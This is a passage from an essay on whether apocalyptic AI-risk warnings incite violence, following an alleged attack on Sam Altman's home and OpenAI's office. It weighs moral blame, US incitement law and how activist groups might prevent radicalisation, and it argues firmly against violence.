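One argument against violence is that it would not work. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, and he considers murdering the head of a lab. The company would appoint a successor within days, its thousands of engineers would carry on, and its rivals would not slow down. Politicians who had been considering a treaty to limit AI might refuse to be seen giving in to a murderer. If the murder raised the risk from 20% to 20.1%, he would have killed someone and, by his own reasoning, made extinction more likely, a mistake that higher stakes would only make worse.

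This answer depends on the facts, so it may not restrain someone who is convinced his attack would succeed. A moral rule against murder is safer, because it does not require a frightened 20-year-old to predict the politics of AI correctly. Most people in the movement presumably accept that rule, as people generally do. Dossier is wrong to assume that everyone who fears extinction must be a strict utilitarian.

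In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on dangerous AI. Critics often cite this as a call for violence, but he has distinguished the use of force to uphold law from private violence, most recently in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which concedes that all government ultimately rests on violence. This is an ordinary distinction, since people who want the police to arrest burglars, at gunpoint if necessary, are not telling their neighbours to shoot them. Still, a careless or disturbed reader could remember the bombing without the ban it was meant to enforce, so Yudkowsky had good reason to choose a less vivid example.

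### Cause, blame and incitement

Krishnan's word "incite" conflates three questions: whether the warnings helped cause the attack, whether the people who gave them are morally to blame, and whether those people broke the law.

A warning can help cause an attack even if the person who gave it is not at fault. For example, a newspaper might accurately report that a factory has poisoned a river, and a father whose child is ill might read the article and burn down the factory owner's house. The fire would not have happened without the article, but few people would blame the reporter.

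Wright went further, saying that speakers are not morally responsible for inspiring acts they did not support or mean to encourage. This is too generous, because speakers can be at fault for carelessness as well as malice. A radio host who calls a doctor a murderer every night and reads out her address would deserve some blame if a listener shot her, even if the host had never wanted that. It seems fair to ask whether speakers had good grounds for what they said, whether they singled out particular people, and whether they discouraged violence.

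By that standard, the short 2023 statement on extinction is blameless. Elmore's sign saying that humanity "can't survive smarter-than-human AI" is more alarming and much more certain, but she accuses nobody in it, and her organisation forbids violence. Reichstadter deserves criticism for the remark about bullets, whether or not anyone acted on it. There is no public evidence that Moreno-Gama saw the remark.

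The legal question is the easiest to answer. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Shouting "Burn it down now!" to an angry crowd holding torches outside an office could meet both conditions, but writing in a book that the company ought to burn some day would not.

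The Court applied the rule strictly in later cases. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it overturned the conviction of a protester who had said the crowd would take the street "later", because that was at most a call for lawbreaking at some indefinite time. *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) was a civil lawsuit over a boycott in Mississippi. A civil rights leader had said in a speech that people who broke the boycott would have their necks broken, but the Court would not hold him liable for violence that happened weeks or months later.

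Yudkowsky's book, PauseAI's campaigns and Altman's warnings do not come close to meeting this standard. Even Reichstadter's post would almost certainly be protected, because it did not tell anyone to act soon. The most explicit call to kill in any of these cases is in the document that Moreno-Gama allegedly carried, which says that he "must lead by example" if he is going to advocate killing. As of 8 July 2026, the charges against him concerned what he allegedly did at Altman's home and OpenAI's office, not his advocacy.

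### Whether the rule would silence true warnings

A rule against any warning that might move an unstable listener to violence would especially restrict the most important warnings. A claim that AI could kill everyone is more likely to provoke someone than a claim that it will make search results slightly worse, but if that claim is true, it is the one the public most needs to hear. The rule would also have stopped Altman from testifying to the Senate about his "worst fears" for the technology, which Abrams counts among the industry's apocalyptic statements.

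In the article, Abrams says that AI leaders must be open about risks but should base what they say on "facts and not fear". This is good advice for anyone who is exaggerating, but it is less helpful to a researcher who has studied the evidence carefully and still thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, because even a calm and accurate statement of that view is frightening. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that it will become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats and violence, although he thinks most leading voices have handled this well so far.

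The movement could drop some of its language without weakening any warning. Reichstadter once said of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." Nobody has produced evidence of this, and the movement's real complaint is that OpenAI's staff are taking a reckless gamble. Stop AI's talk of "attempted murder" also turns a dispute about risk into a claim about intent. It encourages listeners to think of self-defence, which most people believe can justify force.

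Warnings that sound certain are another problem. Unlike "AI might well kill us all, and here is why," the statement "Everyone will be dead in three years" leaves very little room for doubt or political work, and a frightened person who hears it may conclude that he has nothing to lose. Kirchner's remark about criminal records suggests that he thought he had nothing to lose by going to jail.

### Preventing radicalisation without accepting the blame

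Agustín Covarrubias of the charity Kairos did not think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but said people could misread arguments about such high stakes "as justification for extreme action". Preventing radicalisation therefore had to be "an active, ongoing effort", Covarrubias said.

This is more convincing than Krishnan's accusation or a flat denial that the movement has a problem. The movement is not to blame if someone ignores its rules and turns violent, but it should still take precautions against that. One commenter on *You can't trust violence* made a similar complaint about the essay's confident tone. The commenter did not think that people who want to pause AI have a dangerous ideology, but pointed out that dangerous ideologies also treat their core beliefs as plain facts, and said the attack should be a warning to the movement.

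PauseAI argues that it already helps to prevent violence, because frightened people without a peaceful group would be isolated and desperate, with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, and it fits the case of Moreno-Gama, who had no real involvement in the group. It fits Kirchner less well, because he had colleagues, a cause and a public commitment to nonviolence, and still allegedly beat a colleague and renounced nonviolence.

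Kirchner's colleagues knew him well enough to notice the change and call the police. Nobody was in that position with Moreno-Gama. PauseAI's moderators had seen an ambiguous message, Stop AI's had seen his question about violence, and the podcast's hosts had seen the remark about "Luigi-ing" executives. Each was fairly weak evidence, since people often say such things online and do nothing, but together they might have persuaded someone to talk to him or contact his family. There is no public sign that the three groups shared what they had seen.

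The groups could make this more likely by giving their moderators a shared contact, ideally someone trained in threat assessment, and by asking them to pass on worrying messages as well as banning the sender. But activists would reasonably dislike other activists keeping files on them, and most of the people moderators reported would be harmless. A ban alone is easier, but it cuts a troubled person off from the few people who share his fear and might talk him out of violence.
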